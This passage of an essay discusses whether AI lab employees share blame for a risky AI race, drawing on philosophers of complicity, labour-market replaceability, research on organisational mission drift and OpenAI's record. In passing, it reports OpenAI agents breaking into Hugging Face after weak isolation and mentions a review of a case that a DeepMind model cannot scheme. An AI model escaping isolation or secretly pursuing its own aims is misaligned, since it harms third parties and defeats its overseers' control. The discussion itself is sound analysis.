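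The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leading country pauses and the country behind rushes to catch up. In the model, the country behind stops rushing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when it has fewer chips. If the model is right, the United States might achieve more by showing China what went wrong at Hugging Face than by restricting its access to chips. Amodei has welcomed a new hotline on which the two governments can report AI incidents to each other.

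American companies could agree to a smaller slowdown without waiting for China. If they are six months ahead, they could all slow down by three months and still be in front. They would need a way to measure the slowdown, inspectors and legal permission. A company that refused even this couldn't fairly give competition with China as its reason.

The companies may also disagree about how much they would want to slow down if everyone joined in. In his response to Amodei's second essay, thezvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Amodei calls a pause infeasible, and also undesirable because AI has benefits and he thinks people can build it safely. So he might well say no, and an employee who joined Anthropic hoping it would stop if everyone else did should ask him before relying on that.

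## Whether an employee shares the blame when someone else would do the work

If a company keeps competing because its rivals would carry on without it, its employees can make the same argument about their own work. If an engineer who trains models resigns, the lab will hire someone else, and the next model will come out a few weeks late at most. The world will be in about as much danger as before, so it seems odd to blame her for the danger.

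Philosophers disagree about whether people can share the blame for a harm they couldn't have prevented. An engineer who believes someone else would do the same work may also be mistaken, because labs can seldom replace anyone completely.

### Arendt's question to the cog

After the Second World War, Nazi officials on trial often said that if they hadn't done what they did, somebody else would have. Hannah Arendt accepted this in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964). A bureaucracy works only if it can replace each of its cogs, and she thought Hitler was right to call himself the one irreplaceable man in Germany. But she argued that a court tries a person rather than a bureaucracy, so when a defendant says he was only a cog, the court asks why he became one or went on being one.

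The defendant has explained why the harm would have happened anyway, but not why he was the one to do it. A lab engineer facing Arendt's question might say that she finds the work fascinating, that it pays well, or that she expects AI to cure diseases. Some of these answers are better than others, but each gives her a reason to want the job herself, which "someone else would do it" does not.

If being replaceable were enough to excuse people, it would have excused Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps and whose trial Arendt had reported on. No AI engineer resembles Eichmann, and the comparison relies only on the fact that he was replaceable too. An engineer can still argue that building AI isn't wrong, but that argument doesn't depend on whether someone else would replace her.

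Arendt accepts that circumstances can reduce blame. She thought people living under the Nazis could avoid sharing in the regime's crimes only by withdrawing from public life altogether. Machine learning engineers have less of an excuse, because they can take well-paid jobs in other industries, such as banking.

Arendt also accepts complete powerlessness as a valid excuse, but for the people who withdrew rather than those who stayed in their posts. Those who stayed had called the others irresponsible, and she replies that nobody can be responsible for events they have no power over. By the same reasoning, an engineer who really can't change what her lab does isn't abandoning a responsibility when she leaves.

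Many officials who served under Hitler claimed they had stayed to prevent something worse. Arendt grants that this might have made sense if they had tried to overthrow him early on, but few were conspirators. Mostly they accepted one anti-Jewish measure after another, arguing each time that refusing would make things worse. She warns that people who choose the lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil". An employee at an AI lab could take this as a reason to keep a record of what she has actually prevented.

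### George and the keener chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who, unlike Arendt's defendants, had good reasons for taking a job. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, his health is poor, and he can't find work to support his small children. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George is against chemical weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with greater zeal. By accepting, he would help his family and slow the research.

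Utilitarians, who judge an act by how much well-being it produces, think George should obviously accept the job. Williams doubts this in *Against Utilitarianism*. He objects that utilitarianism leaves out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does", as opposed to what other people do. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) calls the utilitarian doctrine "negative responsibility", because it holds George responsible for his rival's research if he could have prevented it. Utilitarianism also requires him to give up a conviction he takes seriously whenever other people's plans change which act would produce the most well-being.

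Williams accepts that consequences can decide the matter. In his companion story, a traveller called Jim comes across a captain who is about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other one. Williams accepts that Jim should perhaps do it, and objects only that utilitarians find the answer too obvious.

A lab employee's situation is usually closer to George's than to Jim's. Jim knows exactly how many people he would save, and the villagers are begging him to accept. An engineer who stays at a lab because her replacement might be more reckless is guessing what the replacement would be like and how much difference recklessness would make, and the people she hopes to protect haven't asked her to stay.

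Jonathan Glover took the other side in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). As a consequentialist, he thinks an act's consequences determine whether it is right. He recognizes that the excuse that someone else would do the work would allow a person to be a hired killer or run a gas chamber, since there is always someone else willing to do it. But he doesn't reject the excuse outright. He argues that people who use it have usually overlooked some of the consequences.

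If George takes the job, he gives up any useful research he might have done elsewhere, and the rival he displaces will probably not choose his next project for its social value. George also makes weapons research a little more respectable among chemists who know him, and he can't campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite, as he could have if he had refused on principle. If he plans to slow the research by working badly on purpose, he will have to deceive his colleagues every day, and Glover doubts that he could keep the habit out of the rest of his life.

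Coxon's resignation had such side effects. Anthropic could presumably find another mathematician, but hiring one would not have ended the public argument he started by resigning. But most people who resign get no such attention. Glover makes the same point about Bertrand Russell, whose refusals the public noticed, and admits that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the weapons job.

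People often confuse "someone else would do it" with "my part is too small to matter". Glover answers the second excuse separately, with a thought experiment. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each eating a bowl of a hundred beans, and each bandit steals one bowl. A week later the bandits return, feeling guilty, and each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers have again lost their whole lunch.

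Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, equal to the loss of one lunch. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) contrasts this with an election, where votes beyond the winning margin change nothing. Work on AI capabilities looks more like the bandits' theft of beans. If a thousand engineers together bring a dangerous system forward by a year, each brings it forward by just under nine hours on average, which is serious when the danger is to eight billion people.

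But this doesn't answer George's colleague. If another engineer would have brought the system forward by the same nine hours, her share of the harm is the same, but her effect on the world is still zero. She needs to know whether her blame depends on her share of the harm or on the difference she makes.

### Sharing a wrong without making a difference

Derek Parfit once thought that a person can act wrongly by joining in a harm that would have happened without them. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, he imagined two men who shoot him at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither man makes a difference to whether Parfit dies, but he argued that each acts wrongly because together they kill him.

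Four years later, in a rough draft titled *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) changed his mind, writing that "the mistake was mine". He holds there that the men together act wrongly, even though neither man's act is wrong if judged only by its actual effects. Whether each man deserves blame depends instead on what he intended and had reason to believe. If each man fired without knowing about the other, both attempted murder. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each did wrong when he agreed, because he made it more likely that the other would fire.

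Replaceability is a weaker excuse than it first seems. An engineer rarely knows that somebody would replace her, so her blame depends on how likely that was, given the evidence she had. A well-known researcher who joins a lab may also persuade others to join.

Parfit also distinguishes two situations that look alike to someone thinking of resigning. Suppose everyone would be safer if many engineers refused to build a dangerous system. In what he calls a *flat valley*, an engineer who refuses alone changes nothing. She should then refuse if there is the slightest chance that enough others will, since she can't make things worse. On a *lower peak*, refusing alone makes things slightly worse, perhaps because a more careless person gets her job.

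An employee may be justified in refusing work even when refusing alone would do harm and enough others are unlikely to join her. If refusing alone would do 1 unit of harm, and refusing along with enough others would do 100 units of good, then refusing has the better expected outcome when the chance that enough others join her is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. She will probably want better odds if she could also lose her salary. A pledge to refuse only if enough others do too would remove most of the risk of refusing alone.

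Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* builds a theory of accountability on what people do together. His best-known example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved about 1,000 aircraft and killed tens of thousands of civilians. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post by a friend of his, explains that 999 bombers would have killed just as many people, so each crew can truthfully say that it made no difference. Kutz still holds the crews accountable because they intentionally took part. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes his principle that people are accountable for what they do together "independently of the actual difference I make".

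Kutz holds that a person can be accountable without deserving punishment. The blog post argues that nobody should charge an individual airman with homicide, but that something would be wrong with an airman who said he didn't care because he hadn't affected the numbers. The airman ought to feel regret, examine what he did and perhaps work for peace, while somebody in Iowa who had nothing to do with the raid has no such duties.

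The theory depends on what counts as taking part. Kutz imagines a pacifist, Miriam, who researches a technology in a university laboratory funded by the US Defense Department. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that nobody can explain her work without mentioning what the Defense Department wants it for. An engineer who says she only speeds up data processing at an AI company is in much the same position, because the company is paying for that speed so it can train a bigger model.

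Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on psychology, because some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no strain between what they do and how they describe it. She would instead ask whether the institution's rules and aims are compatible with that description. Her main example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge. He may have taken the law seriously, but he applied it inside an organisation devoted to mass murder.

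AI companies have no such purpose, so their safety researchers may well be able to describe their work as making AI safer. On Pauer-Studer's approach, though, sincerely believing this isn't enough. If a company's rules let its safety team write reports but never delay a model, a researcher on that team who says she guards the public is describing a job the company hasn't given her.

In a 1980 paper, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of blaming anyone in a large organisation "the problem of many hands", because so many officials contribute to each decision. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he argues that if "someone else would have done it" excuses one person, it must excuse the next for the same reason, and so on until nobody is responsible.

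A consequentialist might accept this result and agree with Parfit that a group can act wrongly even when none of its members does. Thompson objects partly because employees who know in advance that the excuse will work have little reason to be careful. He prefers to count an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had nobody else been ready to do the same thing. By that test, the engineer's work is a cause no matter how many applicants are waiting for her job.

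Thompson also advises people to describe the harm as narrowly as they can. Nobody can say which individual caused an oil spill, but investigators may well find out who skipped the usual precautions on the rig. Nobody can say which employee caused the AI race either, but somebody at OpenAI decided how securely to isolate the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Thompson would also appoint people to look for faults in the organisation that could cause a disaster, and give them enough independence and inside knowledge to do it properly. They would then clearly be to blame if they ignored a fault.

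### A pretraining lead, an alignment researcher and a recruiter

Kutz's theory can tell the engineer that she shares the blame, but it doesn't say how much. Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin have tried to work that out. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, make an accomplice's blame depend on four things:

- *Badness* is how bad the main wrong is.
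- *Responsibility* is how freely the accomplice acted, and whether she knew, or could and should have known, that she was contributing and that the act was wrong.
- *Contribution* is how much she added, including how essential and how direct her part was.
- *Shared purpose* is how far she wanted what the wrongdoers wanted.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, gives the formula that combines them:

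blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility appears in both halves, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint deserves no blame, whatever the robbers take.

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a lab does something seriously wrong by racing. Dana leads its pretraining, Omar researches alignment and Beth recruits engineers. These scores are invented:

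| Employee | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, pretraining lead | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.06 |
| Omar, alignment researcher | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Beth, recruiter | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.22 |

Dana understands the danger, does much of the work and badly wants to beat the other labs. Omar understands the danger equally well and doesn't care who wins, but some of his findings make the models more useful, which helps the company race. Beth hires the people who work on the models but doesn't work on the models herself. She scores half for responsibility because it's debatable how much a recruiter should find out about the dangers of AI.

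If Beth reads her colleagues' public warnings and carries on as before, her responsibility rises to 1 and her blame doubles to 0.44, well above Omar's.

The formula may understate Dana's blame. *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin's précis of their book, distinguishes accomplices from "co-principals", who carry out the wrong together and each bear full responsibility for it. If Dana helped to decide that the company should race, she is a co-principal rather than an accomplice.

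None of the four factors gives Omar credit for the disasters he might prevent, which may also seem unkind to him. Lepora and Goodin deal with that separately. They think contributing to a wrong can still be right if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. An aid agency may have to give supplies to a warlord to stop people starving, and they would rather it admitted to helping him than pretended that its good intentions made the help harmless. By the same reasoning, Omar may be right to stay, which is close to what Carlsmith concluded about his own job.

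In this form, badness affects only the first half of the formula. If the company's wrong were trivial, with a badness of 0.01, Dana's blame would fall only to about 0.51. That is too high, because sharing the aims of people who park illegally can't be half as bad as helping to endanger everyone on Earth. The four factors are a useful list of things to ask about, but nobody should take the totals very seriously.

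Being replaceable reduces only Dana's contribution, and not to zero. Lepora and Goodin count a part as potentially essential if the wrong could have happened in a way that needed it, as with a second assassin who waits in case the first one misses. Katz applies their theory to shoppers and argues that a purchase can contribute causally to a company's wrongdoing without making a difference to it. If a ready replacement halved Dana's contribution, her blame would fall from 1.06 to 0.78.

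### How completely a lab can replace someone

People who say that someone else would do the work tend to imagine a lab with a fixed number of desks. Most labour markets are more flexible than that. When an extra person wants to work in a field, pay falls slightly. Employers then hire a few more people, while some of those already in the field leave for better pay elsewhere. How much each side responds depends on two numbers:

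- The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when pay falls by 1%.
- The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the number of willing workers shrinks when pay falls by 1%.

One extra person then raises total employment by:

demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, with a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 0.5, a newcomer increases the number of willing workers by 0.1%. Pay has to fall by about 0.067% before employers want to hire everyone who still wants to work. The lower pay leads about 0.33 researchers to leave, so the field employs about 0.67 more than before. By the same calculation, a person who quits the field reduces employment by about two thirds of a researcher.

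The answer depends heavily on the elasticities. If hardly anyone else can do the job and the supply elasticity is only 0.1, quitting removes 0.91 of a worker. Recruiters can easily move in from other industries, so if their supply elasticity is 4, Beth's departure would remove only 0.2 of a recruiter. These elasticities are guesses, and a lab with a fixed number of positions would fully replace anyone who left. But an employee who assumes full replacement without looking into it is probably excusing herself too easily.

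Looking only at headcount assumes that one researcher is as good as another. Suppose Dana produces 100 units of progress a year, the best available replacement would produce 80, and the lab needs three months to find him. He produces 60 units in the first year, so the lab loses 40 units because Dana left, and it loses another 20 in each later year until he catches up. If he comes from a rival lab, that lab has to replace him too.

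Pay suggests that a few people are very hard to replace. No company would make the nine-figure offers that Curi reported if it could get nearly the same work for a million dollars. Companies may be paying partly to take a star away from a competitor, which doesn't speed up AI as a whole. Still, researchers who accept such offers can hardly claim that anyone could do their job.

The same reasoning applies to good work. If Omar finds ten dangerous flaws a year and his replacement would have found eight, his contribution to safety is the two extra flaws. Employees are often tempted to discount the harm they do because a replacement would have done it anyway, but forget to discount the good they do for the same reason.

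The argument from influence has a similar problem. An engineer may say that leaving would be pointless because the lab would replace her, and that she is staying to make it more careful. If she and her replacement are interchangeable, he would make it just as careful as she does. To believe both claims, she has to think she is an ordinary engineer with an unusual conscience. That is possible, and George was roughly like that. But her conscience makes a difference only if she does something at work that her replacement wouldn't, such as refusing to approve a test she thinks is inadequate. If she can't think of an example after three years there, her conscience probably makes no more difference than her replacement's would.

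### Where consequentialists and their critics still disagree

If the race is wrong, consequentialists and their critics can both blame Dana. She is hard to replace, so she makes a real difference, and she takes part in the race wholeheartedly.

A consequentialist will say that Beth does very little harm, because the lab could replace her within weeks, and that she might do more good by giving some of her salary to safety research. Kutz would say that she takes part in everything the company does, so she owes something for it even if her own work makes no difference. She could begin to meet that obligation without resigning, by telling job candidates how dangerous some of their future colleagues think the work is. A consequentialist would probably approve of that too, since it might lead a few candidates to turn the job down.

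The hardest disagreement is about a careful engineer who believes a reckless one would take her job if she left. If she is right, a consequentialist thinks she should stay, and all the more so if her replacement would be even worse. Critics find this perverse because it makes everyone else's duties depend on what the least scrupulous person in the field would do. On Williams's view, she may refuse the work without first proving that her refusal makes anyone safer.

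Glover would ask who is harmed by such a refusal. He considers a principle he takes from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that lies may come into the world but not through me, and objects that a person who lives by it may protect his own moral purity while other people suffer for it. He compares such a person to an old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is pulling her out of a lake of fire by an onion, the one thing she ever gave a beggar. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover can admire the character of someone who refuses to take part and still think the refusal was a mistake.

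A critic can answer that consequentialists trust the engineer's forecast that her replacement would be worse too much. She has probably never met her replacement, she has a large salary to protect, and most people think they are more careful than average. A consequentialist can accept all this and advise her to give the forecast little weight. The two sides would then give most engineers similar advice, but they would still disagree about an engineer who had met the next applicant and knew he was reckless.

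## How organisations drift from their founding aims

An engineer who stays at a lab because she is more careful than her likely replacement is relying on the lab to keep wanting careful engineers, and it may not. Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organisation's activities away from its founding purpose. Sociologists have studied it for more than a century and seldom find a moment when anyone decided to abandon the mission.

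### When the means become the end

In the early twentieth century the German Social Democrats became the first socialist party with a million members. The sociologist Robert Michels belonged to it from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). *Oligarchy* (Michels, 1966), an extract from his 1911 book, explains how such a party grows cautious. Workers can win only if they organise, but a million people can't settle everything at mass meetings, so they elect delegates. As the work gets harder, the delegates become salaried officials with skills that ordinary members lack. By then the officials have much to lose if the party takes a risk and the state crushes it.

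In August 1914 the party's members of parliament voted to fund the war, after years of promising solidarity with workers abroad. Admirers of Michels often cite this vote, but it isn't clear that the leaders had departed from their members' views, because many German workers also supported the war and feared a Russian invasion. Michels thought he had found a law that applied to every organisation, whereas Jacobin accepts only "at least a tendency" for officials to dominate large parties.

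Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, describes how staff can come to value rules for their own sake because their organisation needs rules followed reliably and promotes people who follow them. He calls this the displacement of goals. In his example, US officials refused citizenship to Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd over the South Pole, because the expedition had interrupted the five years he had to spend in the country. Balchen had travelled on an American ship to a base called Little America, but the officials wouldn't assume that the base stood on American soil. A safety team could make the same mistake if it came to care more about completing its tests than about finding dangers.

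### Funders and powerful neighbours

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that outsiders control an organisation to the extent that it needs something they have. Their control is strongest when the organisation can't do without the resource, they are free to withhold it, and few others could supply it. A charity that relies on one big donor therefore has more reason to heed that donor's opinions than a charity with ten thousand small donors, which could lose any one of them with little harm.

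Compartamos began in 1990 as a Mexican charity that lent small sums to poor women. It became a company in 2000 and sold shares on the stock exchange in 2007, when it was charging borrowers more than 80% interest a year. It had charged very high rates before the sale too, and had used the profits to reach about ten times as many borrowers as in 2000. Critics said Compartamos had betrayed its mission, but someone who thinks the mission was to lend to as many poor women as possible could say it had served that mission well.

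Organisations also adjust their aims to suit people who could block them. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Philip Selznick found that the TVA had won local support by handing much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges and their allies, who mostly served better-off farmers. He called this co-optation. The TVA built its dams, but it sided with these partners against other federal agencies that helped poorer farmers. It also gave up a plan to keep wide strips of reservoir shoreline in public ownership.

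A later history, *Power Plays*, re-examines Selznick's account and explains the TVA's early years more by open conflict and ruthless domination. Whichever account is right, the TVA had lost much of its local support by the mid-1970s, when farmers, electricity customers, unions and coal suppliers were in revolt against it, according to American Heritage's *What has befallen “the greatest peacetime achievement of twentieth-century America”*.

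### Nothing went wrong last time

The night before NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, argued against the launch. They feared that the cold would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the rockets' joints. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into flight, killing all seven people on board.

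In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the decision to launch Challenger back through several years of shuttle flights. Engineers had repeatedly found damaged O-rings after flights, but because the shuttles had landed safely, they came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people depart from a safety standard, no disaster follows, and the departure becomes the new standard. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains that this also reversed the burden of proof at NASA, which had once required people to show that a launch was safe but by 1986 required anyone who wanted a delay to show that it was unsafe. Nobody had to be reckless for this to happen, and Vaughan thought the managers sincerely believed in the decision to launch.

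The space shuttle flew 24 times before the *Challenger* disaster, and those flights were weaker evidence of its safety than NASA thought. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance that all 24 returned safely.

Barkett and colleagues find the same pattern at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and at Boeing before the two 737 MAX crashes. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found it in all five industries it covered, from rail to healthcare. In Boeing's case, the regulator had drifted too. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification on the government's behalf, and managers at the Federal Aviation Administration overruled their own engineers' objections. But all three cases ended in disaster, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they show how drift works, not how often it ends that way. Plenty of organisations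 must have bent a safety rule for decades without hurting anyone, and some of those rules were probably too strict.

### Who leaves and who joins

An organisation can also change without anyone in it changing their mind. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation gets worse, the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained loudest, are often the first to leave.

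Michels worried more about who joins. He wrote that as party posts became secure and influential, they attracted the most talented and ambitious members, who might otherwise have led an opposition. The party and the unions ran a school in Berlin to train officials. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already had jobs in the movement, 49 got one as soon as the course finished, and 40 had to go back to manual labour. Michels wrote that students who did not get a post tended to become discontented with the party. This is good evidence that people wanted the jobs, but it doesn't show that they cared less about socialism than the old members did.

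Growth alone can sharply reduce the share of employees who joined a company for its mission. Suppose a company has 100 employees, 60 of whom joined for the mission. It grows to 800, and 30% of the newcomers join for the mission. The share falls from 60% to 34%, although nobody has left. If the 20 most committed employees then resign, it falls only to 32%. In a fast-growing company, hiring can easily do more than resignations to change what the typical employee wants, even though resignations get more attention. The resignations matter more if the 20 held senior posts.

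### How people excuse themselves

The psychologist Albert Bandura thought that most people have moral standards and feel bad when they break them, so they find ways to avoid the feeling. He called this moral disengagement and listed eight forms. For example, people give a harmful act a milder name, compare it with something worse, or tell themselves that the responsibility belongs to the whole group. In 2005 Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo published a survey of 246 staff at three prisons in the American South. The staff who carried out executions were more morally disengaged than the guards who took no part in them. But a survey can't show whether the work changed them or whether people who already thought that way were more willing to do it.

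In *Ethical Fading* (2004), Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick described how a person can stop noticing that a decision has a moral side because she thinks of it as a business or engineering decision. In an earlier experiment, they asked people to play manufacturers who had agreed to cut pollution. Those who faced a small fine for breaking the agreement were more likely to break it than those who faced none, apparently because the fine led them to consider what breaking it would cost rather than whether they should keep their promise.

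If people stop noticing moral questions, a reminder might help them notice again. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely tested this in 2008. They paid students for each number puzzle solved and let some students report their own scores, which allowed them to cheat. Beforehand, some students tried to recall the Ten Commandments and others tried to recall ten books they had read at school. Among the students who could cheat, those who had tried to recall the Commandments claimed to have solved an average of 1.45 fewer puzzles than those who had tried to recall books.

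The result became famous, but it didn't replicate. In 2018 Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published a coordinated attempt to repeat the experiment in 19 laboratories with 4,674 participants. People who had recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 *more* puzzles, a difference that could easily be chance. A company probably can't protect its mission just by reminding staff of it.

There is better evidence that people's judgement follows their interests. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues, pairs of students played the two sides in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. They bargained over real money and earned a bonus for correctly guessing what a judge had awarded. When the students knew their side before they read the evidence, the plaintiffs guessed about $18,500 higher than the defendants, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side afterwards, the gap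 was about $6,900, and 6% failed to settle. The same researchers had found a gap of about $14,500 in an earlier version of the experiment.

People judge their own pay in a similar way. Babcock and two colleagues asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which nearby districts were comparable to theirs, which matters in pay negotiations. On average, the districts the unions named paid teachers $711 a year more than those the boards named. The gap was only about 2.4% of a salary, and some negotiators may have chosen districts tactically. An AI researcher with shares worth millions has much more money at stake. The lawsuit experiment suggests Saunders was wise to write down his principles before he read Anthropic's position on a safety bill.

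### What happened to hospitals and lenders

Some mission-led organisations leave good enough records for researchers to measure drift. Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, studied 73,503 hospital admissions of Americans aged 65 and over between 1984 and 1995. Of the 3,645 hospitals, 133 changed from public or non-profit ownership to for-profit. Hospitals often convert because they are in financial trouble, and some convert to raise money from shareholders. The researchers suspected that new owners would cut care that patients can't easily judge, so they looked at deaths up to a year after admission, which outsiders rarely trace back to a hospital.

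One to two years after a hospital became for-profit, its patients were about 9 percentage points more likely to die within a year than patients at the same hospital five or more years before the conversion, after adjusting for their health. That is a large increase, given that about 27% of all the patients died within a year, but the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 2 to 17 points. The difference disappeared from the third year, although a comparison of hospitals within the same area still showed a gap of about 5 points. Staffing fell and then partly recovered over the same period, so the new owners may have cut too many staff and then realised their mistake. Deaths did not rise in this way at hospitals that gave up for-profit status, which makes the disruption of a sale a less likely cause.

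Other data fit the idea that owners make cuts where nobody will notice. Sloan found in *Hospital Ownership Conversions* that converting to for-profit status had no effect on in-hospital deaths, which are easy to notice, but that more patients developed complications from pneumonia.

Hospitals that became for-profit in later years did better. Karen Joynt and colleagues compared 237 converting hospitals with 631 similar ones (HealthDay, *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins*, 2014). Profit margins rose by 2.2% at the hospitals that converted and by 0.4% at the others (The Incidental Economist, *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*). Death rates, quality of care and the share of poor patients didn't change meaningfully. Ashish Jha, the senior researcher, concluded that anyone who wants better hospital care should regard ownership status as "a distraction"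 (Harvard Gazette, *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health*, 2014). That goes a little far, because his team had no reliable measure of charity care, the part of a hospital's mission that a profit-seeking owner has most reason to drop.

Research on other kinds of care is just as mixed. *Corporate Profits and the Health of Americans* cites a 25.4% rise in falls, infections and similar harms to patients after private equity firms bought hospitals. But *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful change in how many patients were hospitalised after such firms bought family doctors' practices. Nursing homes in the United States and Sweden that turned for-profit got worse on some measures, according to *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*.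 Homes that became non-profit generally improved, but they began improving before they converted, so ownership can't explain all of the improvement.

Researchers who study microfinance, the business of lending small sums to poor people, usually measure drift by average loan size, since poorer people borrow less. *Mission Drift in Microfinance* (2009) used 2007 data on 600 lenders in 84 countries and found that those commercialising rapidly were making larger loans and reaching wealthier clients. But *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) used 11 years of data on 379 lenders in 74 countries and found that the average loan across the industry had not grown and that lenders had not moved towards city customers. Higher profits and higher costs did each tend to go with larger loans.

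These findings are compatible, because the industry's average can stay the same if new lenders keep starting out among the poorest borrowers while the most profitable old ones move upmarket. A stable average is therefore weak evidence that a founder's own organisation won't drift.

### What slows drift

The hospital studies suggest that letting outsiders see results helps. By the time of Joynt's study, the US government was publishing hospitals' quality scores, and campaign groups were pressing for safer care. The Incidental Economist quotes the researchers as suggesting that, for this reason, findings from the 1990s might no longer hold. Nobody has shown that public scores made the difference, but if they did, good measurement can protect patients even when the owner wants a profit. However, it can protect only what is measured, and charity care might still have fallen.

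A charter can protect a mission if somebody outside the organisation is able and willing to enforce it, but that enforcer has interests too, and they may match the founder's only by luck. The chocolate maker Milton Hershey left control of his company to a trust that funds a school for poor children. In 2002 the trustees tried to sell the company, but gave up after Pennsylvania's attorney general persuaded a court to block them. The attorney general was running for governor at the time, and voters were worried about jobs in the town of Hershey. The sale might have made the school safer, because its money depended heavily on chocolate.

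Barkett and colleagues doubt that extra rules will do much by themselves, because normalisation happens among people who follow the rules. They want safety staff who can stop a release and who don't answer to managers under pressure to ship. They also want written replies to anyone who raises a safety objection, and outside investigators who publish what they find and don't depend on the companies for money or access. They would require fresh evidence of safety for each new generation of AI, because the previous generation's clean record proves little.

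Outside reviewers can find a lot with few resources. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six people working about a day a week for three months found substantial gaps in Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models couldn't do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. But all they could do was publish their criticisms, and they could do that only because the company had published its argument. A regulator could force a company to respond, though Tenbrunsel and Messick's experiment suggests that a fine that is too small could be worse than none.

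### The signs to look for

Each kind of drift should leave different traces in a company's history:

| How the drift happens | What an outsider could look for |
|---|---|
| Means become ends | Leaders keep pursuing growth or a technical lead after their original reason for it has gone |
| Dependence on funders | Promises change just before or after a large deal, in a direction the funder wants |
| Accommodation of powerful outsiders | A partner or government gains a say over a programme, and the organisation starts defending that partner's interests |
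| Small departures become normal | One exception justifies the next, and people who urge caution have to prove there is a danger |
| Selection | People leave after disputes about the mission, and recruits give other reasons for joining |
| Self-serving judgement | Staff find new names for things they used to refuse to do, and their views shift when their pay does |

None of these signs is proof of drift. A company might change a promise the week after a funding deal because it learned something new, and the timing might be a coincidence. The evidence is stronger if several signs appear together, or if an organisation keeps changing its mind in ways that benefit it financially.

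Outsiders can easily count the words a company uses, but the counts are weak evidence of whether it has become safer. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) reports a fivefold increase in OpenAI's use of "safety" on its website in 2023–2024, but the word had also moved from technical benchmarks towards risk and governance. "Policy" changed meaning more completely. In the early articles, it was mostly a technical term for the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions. It would be more useful to know how often the company's safety staff have delayed a release and whether they still can.

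## OpenAI's record against its founding promises

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, and has done so. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays twice, and had held up other models by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and campaigners critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the court transcript and finds this encouraging. However, outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed or why.

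OpenAI has kept that safeguard but has dropped or loosened several others since 2015. It usually gave a reason, and some of the reasons were good.

### A charity that needed billions

In December 2015 OpenAI promised to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". It also said it would share any patents with the world and strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Its backers, who included Elon Musk, committed $1 billion.

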